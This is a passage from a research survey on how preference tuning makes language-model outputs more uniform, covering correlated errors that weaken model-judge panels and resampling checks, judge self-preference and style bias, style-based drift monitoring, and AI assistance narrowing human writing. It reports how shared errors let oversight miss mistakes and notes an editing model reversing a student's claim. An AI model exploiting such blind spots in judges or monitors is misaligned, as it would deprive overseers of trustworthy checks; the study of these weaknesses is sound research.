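Another common check is to ask the same question several times and distrust answers that keep changing. This check misses mistakes that the model repeats. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. They counted a wrong answer as confident if its average probability per token was at least 95%. The base models each gave 38 to 104 confident wrong answers, and the tuned models each gave 560 to 2,061.

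They also measured how well disagreement among repeated answers separates wrong answers from right ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned models. This difference is the most direct evidence that tuning can weaken a method of oversight.

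The size of the effect is less certain, because the paper's tables give different counts for the same models. For example, tuned Qwen3 8B has 1,768 confident errors in one table and 924 in another. The chat template also explains part of the increase. The base version of Mistral 7B made 63 confident errors, while the tuned version made 864 with the same kind of plain prompt and 1,630 with its chat template.

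### Agreement among models that share mistakes

A second model can catch errors that resampling the first model misses, but only if the two make different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed two collections of multiple-choice answers, from 71 and 349 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in the smaller collection and 42% in the larger one. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

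Random choice is a weak baseline, because some questions are harder than others and some wrong options are more tempting. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) added question difficulty to the baseline in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, much of the excess correlation disappeared or turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers, so a mistake that all the models share makes the question look hard. When they analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, but the correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that the data can't settle which explanation is right. The cause matters less to someone relying on a second model to catch errors, because a mistake that both models make goes unnoticed either way.

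Shared errors reduce the value of a panel of judges. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much evidence as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically. With 100 people's majority answer as the standard, the error correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

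Sampling one judge repeatedly adds even less independent information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated votes by Qwen3 models. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes provide only as much information as 1.04 independent votes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent judges on 400 pairs of answers. Its "frontier" judges are six leading models from four companies.

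| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Combining the three frontier judges adds little to the accuracy of any one of them. Their combined vote is still more accurate than that of the much more independent mixed panel, because each frontier judge makes so few errors. A panel's independence helps determine how far to trust a unanimous verdict, but it doesn't make up for inaccurate judges.

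Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula behind this trade-off. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 30% of false claims and their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.36, both models accept 16.6% of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this share to 14.5%, while lowering both error rates to 20% instead reduces it to 9.8%. In experiments that read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, the share rose slightly.

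They also propose a check for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. An evaluator asks both models about two opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The check can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Judges also favor models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure resemblance with a score called CAPA:

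(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA measures how much two models agree beyond chance. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option if each samples from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same average probability on the correct option would reach. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models that had a higher CAPA with them, and the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although their real accuracies were 41% and 51%.

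### Does tuning make mistakes more alike?

Neither Goel and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues isolate the effect of tuning. In their main analysis, Kim and colleagues compare models across companies, architectures and levels of accuracy, not base models with their tuned versions. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that this trend is steeper among tuned models than among base models. The steeper trend could reflect other differences between the two groups of models.

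A smaller comparison in the same paper is closer to what's needed, because it uses base and tuned versions of the same models. CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the tuned ones, and it rose in all five pairings. However, CAPA can rise just because models become more confident. Suppose two models favor the same answer to every two-option question, and that answer is right half the time. If both give it a probability of 60%, CAPA is 0.04. If both give it 90%, CAPA is 0.64, even though neither model's preferred answers have changed. Since tuning does make models more confident, researchers should repeat the comparison using only each model's top answer.

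Hossain and colleagues trained three models to judge answers, using the reinforcement learning method GRPO, and compared the judges' errors before and after. The average error correlation among the judges fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But the models were already tuned, and the training lasted only 100 steps on about 200 pairs. The test shows that this extra training didn't produce the high correlations of the frontier judges, but it doesn't show that tuning in general is harmless.

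Models that write similarly also may not make similar mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models' answers to 100 of the open-ended requests behind *Artificial Hivemind*, then checked how often the same models chose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. It measured structural similarity by how much space was saved by compressing two answers together instead of separately, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters. Pairs with less similar structure shared fewer wrong answers, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Similarity of meaning didn't help predict shared errors after accounting for structure. So two models that both compare time to a river won't necessarily miss the same bug, and a narrow range of topics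 is weak evidence that models make the same mistakes.

### When style affects the ratings

A tuned model may also get better ratings because the judge favors its style. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five automated judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and two human annotators averaged 57%. The sample is too small to show that the annotators had a preference, but most of the judges clearly favored markdown more than they did. If developers use such judges to label preference data, they could teach a new model to use markdown everywhere. Evidence of human bias toward familiar style is weaker, as the studies of promoted words and typical text showed.

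The survey *Deep Research* (2025) says that automated judges may prefer longer answers, but this varies by task. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), the correlation between length and score was at most 0.15, and the top-scoring answers were shorter than those scored just below them. Evaluators therefore need to check their own judge for this preference, preferably against human ratings.

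One correction adds style to the usual model of pairwise choices:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + w × s)))

Here d is A's advantage in quality, s is the difference in length or formatting, and w is how much the judge rewards that difference. If a tuned model wins 60% of comparisons with its base, then d + ws = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. If formatting accounts for 0.30 of that, d is 0.11 and the corrected win rate is 53%.

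Uniform style makes it harder to correct model comparisons for the effect of style. If the tuned model always uses headings and the base model never does, comparing the two can't separate a preference for headings from a preference for the tuned model's content. The evaluator needs other models whose formatting varies, or versions of the same answers with and without headings. Correcting for style can also remove credit for real quality, since a table or a longer explanation sometimes helps the reader.

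### Style as a check on a new version

Changes in a model's behavior are easier to measure when its outputs vary less. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of δ in a score's average at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 16σ²/δ² independent texts from each version of the model, where σ is the standard deviation of the score among texts. Halving σ therefore cuts the number of texts needed to a quarter. For a shift of 1 point, each version needs about 140 texts if σ is 3 and about 35 if σ is 1.5.

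Stable habits also help identify which model is behind a service. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites a method that uses answers to eight specially written questions to tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) reports that simple statistics clearly separate model families after a few thousand tokens. Tuning may make identification easier, since grammar-based classifiers recognized tuned models more readily than base models. However, those tests compared models with people, not with one another.

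Detecting a change within one model takes a finer test. *You've Changed* (2025) compares features such as word count and the share of long words using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of the old version's answers and 55% of the new version's have fewer than 200 words, the gap is at least 25 percentage points. With 200 independent answers from each version, a gap above about 14 points is significant at the 5% level. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead compares the embeddings of answers to a fixed set of prompts.

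A routine check could combine such tests with the register and topic scores from earlier sections. The researcher uses the same sampling settings and the same set of prompts, of several types, each time, and collects at least two batches of outputs from the old version before the new one arrives. The results in the table are invented.

| Score | Old version, batch 1 | Old version, batch 2 | New version |
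|---|---|---|---|
| Median words per answer | 310 | 305 | 315 |
| Average on dimension 1 (involved) | −2.1 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| Standard deviation of dimension 1 across prompts | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Effective number of story settings | 6.2 | 5.7 | 3.0 |

The averages have hardly moved, so a check for displacement would pass the new version. But its register now varies much less between prompts, and its stories use about half as many settings. The two old batches show how much the scores differ by chance, which is easy to underestimate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions in which outputs from an unchanged version disagreed with each other 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Bootstrapping over prompts would show whether the differences in the table are larger than chance.

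Cost affects how often anyone will run the check. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Counting words and grammatical features is cheap once the models have generated the texts, because no second model is needed to grade them.

A style check would miss changes that don't affect style, such as a model starting to give wrong drug doses in the same tone or behaving badly on one prompt in ten thousand. It can also miss a large change in wording if the researcher tracks the wrong features. The rise of "goblin" in ChatGPT would barely affect a register score, though a keyness test would find it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study, found Claude models returning empty data files or writing JavaScript when the task required Python. One database function passed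 a safety test one day and failed it the next. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a test of ChatGPT-5 that was repeated two months later under the same model name, by which time the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. A change in style is therefore a good reason to rerun accuracy and safety tests, but those tests are still needed when style is stable.

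## What uniform output means for the diversity of human writing and ideas

Uniform model output makes human writing more uniform only if people adopt much of what the models write. Many experiments have tested this by comparing people who write with a model to people who write alone. Nearly all of them used only tuned models, so they can show that assistance makes people's texts more alike, but not that tuning is the reason. One experiment also included a base model.

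### Essays written with a base or a tuned model

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 freelance writers to write short essays on ten topics, such as whether colleges should pay athletes. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 (davinci) and one with the tuned model InstructGPT (text-davinci-003), in random order and on different topics. With either model, the writer could press the tab key to see five possible continuations of the text, then accept, edit or ignore them. They collected 300 essays, ten for each topic and condition.

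The writers used the two models about equally. They accepted a suggestion about 70% of the times they asked for one. GPT-3 wrote 36% of the characters in the essays written with its help, and InstructGPT wrote 32% in the essays written with its help. Padmakumar and He used another model to summarize each essay as a list of key points, then compared the lists for essays on the same topic.

| Score | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
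|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between essays' key points (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Distinct five-word sequences | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

InstructGPT increased the overlap by 8% compared with writing alone, and its scores for key points differed significantly from those for both writing alone and GPT-3. GPT-3 had no significant effect on the overlap. The tests probably overstate the certainty of these results because they treat the essays' overlap scores as independent. Each score comes from comparisons with the same few essays, and most writers contributed several essays.

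Keystroke logs showed that InstructGPT's key points were more alike than GPT-3's, while the writers' own key points were about equally alike with either model. So the similarity seems to have come from InstructGPT's contributions, not from the writers thinking more alike. Ratings of ten essays from each condition showed no clear difference in quality, so GPT-3's greater variety doesn't seem to have come from worse writing.

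This is the most direct evidence that tuning affects the diversity of human writing, but it is old. Padmakumar and He collected the essays between March and July 2023, using models that OpenAI had released in 2020 and 2022. The newer model also had a newer base, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. People also now often ask a chatbot for a whole draft rather than the next few words. A new experiment could address all three problems by using the base and tuned versions of one current model and letting writers ask for whole drafts.

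### Better stories that are more alike

A tuned model can also make texts more similar when it supplies only the idea. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. One group had no help, another could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people, who didn't know which writers had access to GPT-4, rated the stories, including their usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable they were.

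| Change compared with no help | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0 to 100) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The similarity scores of the unaided stories spanned 8.1 points, so the increases in similarity equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. The standard deviation would have been a better basis for comparison, because a range depends only on the two most extreme stories. Access to more ideas improved the ratings but hardly reduced the similarity. Most of the improvement was in stories by people who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using the model but readers get less varied stories.

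Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found that people do better on creative tasks when they use AI, but that their work is more alike. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* covers 44 studies and finds an improvement of 0.54 standard deviations (95% interval 0.27 to 0.81), though with signs of publication bias. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 effects from 19 studies and found that people's work was more similar when they used AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as d = 0.33, which is small and not explained by publication bias. If similarity scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of this size means that the average AI-assisted text is more similar to the others than about 63% of unassisted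 texts are.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that similarity increased most when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. In a few studies, people's ideas remained more alike on new tasks after they had stopped using the AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer consider this finding tentative. If it holds up, the effect would be broader than the one Padmakumar and He observed, in which writers' own contributions stayed as varied as before.

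The effect also depends on what people leave to the model. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) found that people who had ChatGPT generate content produced less varied essays and stories than other participants. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) found no significant increase in the similarity of stories' genres when people still helped develop the ideas and outline. But that study sorted stories into only nine genres, so it could have missed similarities in plot. Doshi and Hauser used a finer measure and found that stories became more similar even though GPT-4 had supplied only a starting idea.

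### What survives when a model rewrites a text

People also use models to polish texts they have already written. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT, and scored every text for the complexity of its language. Their paper, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), reports that rewriting reduced the variance of these scores by 21% to 50%, which lowers the standard deviation by 11% to 29%.

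The whole project covers more than 880,000 texts, but this range applies to the rewriting experiments. It also does not show some exceptions. For two of the prompts, the paper gives results for twelve combinations of model, prompt and source. The variance fell in eleven of them, significantly in ten. In the twelfth, where Llama corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose by 23%.

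Sourati and colleagues conclude that the content largely survived, because 87% of the rewritten texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95 with their originals. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. Three models, including GPT-5 mini, revised the same drafts using the same feedback. The students' revisions moved the embeddings a little, in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and in a shared direction, even when the prompt asked only for minimal edits. When Claude Haiku edited the grammar of one essay, it reversed the student's claim, changing "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

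Both sets of measurements can be correct, because they measure different things. Sourati and colleagues compared each rewritten text with its own original, using a single similarity score for the whole text. Reversing a conclusion may change only a few words, so the score can still be very high. The score also doesn't measure whether different texts have become more similar to each other. Suppose two originals have a similarity of 0.80. If a model moves each text toward the other until it has a similarity of 0.95 with its own original, the two new versions will be almost identical.

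A similarity of 0.95 can also be less impressive than it looks, because texts written independently can score high too. Doshi and Hauser, who also used OpenAI embeddings like Sourati and colleagues, found an average similarity of 0.83 between stories written without AI help and AI ideas that the writers had never seen.

Abdulhai and colleagues have a better baseline, since they know how the students revised their own drafts. But embeddings respond to style as well as meaning. When making general revisions, the models removed 40% to 60% of the pronouns and added many adjectives, so some of the shared shift is probably a change in style. Counting how often a revision reversed an essay's conclusion would test the change in meaning more directly.

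Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. About half of those 55 had the model write a large part of the essay. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people without access. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30% would rise to 51%. The heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them.

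The neutral essays fit tuned models' tendency to combine several views in one answer. However, the participants chose how much to use the model, and those without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, though it would dilute any effect of heavy use.

Losing stylistic variety matters even when the meaning survives, because style carries information about the writer. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess traits such as age group, gender and political affiliation from people's texts. When the programs were tested on rewritten versions, their F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell by 0.05 to 0.09 but stayed above chance. Because the programs were trained on the originals, their scores would also fall if rewriting shifted everyone's style without narrowing it. Training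 new programs on the rewritten texts would show how much of the information was lost.

### Changes in published text

Experiments show what AI assistance can do, but not how much it has changed the writing that people publish. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on 490,000 English web pages collected between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages collected in 2021, which gives a rough idea of its false-positive rate.

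Features typical of chatbots have also spread. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the table compares early 2023 with early 2026.

| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 55.5 |
| Words such as "delve" and "tapestry" | 11.9 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The vocabulary figure reached 25.7 by early 2024 and has changed little since, while most of the increase in em dashes came after 2024. Because these are averages, they show that the web's style has shifted but don't show that pages have become more alike.

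Adding AI pages with a uniform style to a collection of human pages can make the collection more varied at first. Suppose human pages have a standard deviation of 5 on some style score, AI pages have a standard deviation of 3, and the two averages are 10 points apart.

| Share of AI pages | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of all pages | 25 | 32 | 42 | 20 | 9 |

The variance rises while human and AI styles coexist and falls only when one dominates. If the two styles had the same average, the variance would fall from the start. Researchers studying trends should therefore report the spread among human texts and among AI texts separately.

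Sourati and colleagues measured spread over time in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. The variance in complexity followed a steeper downward trend in all three after ChatGPT's release, though it had already been falling among the abstracts. The share of AI-written texts in earlier months helped predict the variance in later months for stories and abstracts, but not for news.

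This pattern is consistent with AI use reducing variety, but other changes over the same period could also explain it. The Reddit result is also fragile because the test used the previous 20 months of data to predict each month, and only two years of data followed ChatGPT's release.

Published writing may be losing variety of ideas while gaining variety of words. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared college application essays by 372,793 people from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays had more varied words but less varied ideas, both within and between essays. Raters found the later essays more creative, apparently because of the words, so readers may not notice that the ideas are less varied. Tuning similarly made Olmo 3's stories more varied in wording but more alike in meaning.

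The before-and-after comparison may also reflect changes in admissions. In June 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions, which may have changed what applicants wrote about. But AI use had the same effect in three controlled experiments by Moon and colleagues, which makes AI a more convincing explanation for at least part of the trend.

AI can also change which points people raise in professional writing. Abdulhai and colleagues examined 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Each paper had one review that a detector classified as human and one it classified as AI-generated. The human reviews were 58% more likely to criticize a paper's clarity, while the AI reviews were 136% more likely to discuss reproducibility. Human reviews gave an average score of 4.13 and AI reviews 4.43, a much smaller gap than the full point reported in the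 paper's abstract. Differences between papers can't explain the gap, because both sets of reviews cover the same papers. Like the Pew figures, though, these results show a shift rather than a loss of variety.

### Tuning and shared use as separate causes

People's texts can become more alike because each model repeats itself or because many people use the same model. To see how the two causes combine, suppose everyone asks for a story idea and uses the first one they get. Suppose also that two answers from a varied model share an idea 25% of the time, and two answers from a narrow model share one 80% of the time. The table shows how often two people end up with the same idea.

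| Kind of model | Everyone uses one model | Users split evenly among five models with no ideas in common |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | 25% | 5% |
| Narrow | 80% | 16% |

If people were spread evenly across five models whose most frequent ideas did not overlap, two people would use the same model only a fifth of the time, so each percentage would fall to a fifth of its value. If all five models had the same most frequent ideas, switching between them would make no difference. Real models are somewhere in between, since they share settings, such as the lighthouse, more than names.

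Padmakumar and He's experiment provides some evidence that tuning plays a role. Everyone in the GPT-3 condition used the same model, yet their essays didn't become significantly more alike. Sharing a model therefore had little effect in this experiment unless the model was tuned, but the tuned model was built on a different base model, which leaves some doubt about whether tuning was the cause.

Sharing a tuned model doesn't always make people's work converge either. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by generating 300 story plots with ten AI personas. Writers who received these plots produced stories about as varied as those of people without help. The paper suggests that convergence comes from uniform deployment rather than an inherent limit of generative AI. But deployment and tuning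 are hard to separate. Many people type similar short requests and get the chatbot's default style and ideas, which tuning helps make narrow. The persona results show that a provider could offset this by varying instructions that users don't see.

Ideas can also converge for reasons unrelated to chatbots. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 67.9 million research papers from 1980 to 2024. Scientists who used AI methods gained individually, but research became narrower collectively. Those methods include traditional machine learning, which involves no preference tuning. Research may have narrowed because AI draws researchers toward problems with plenty of data.

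*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier experiments covered only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users. A better test would randomly assign writers to the base or tuned version of a model, and have some groups share one model while others use several. It could estimate the effects of tuning and of sharing a model separately, and show whether each makes the other's effect worse.
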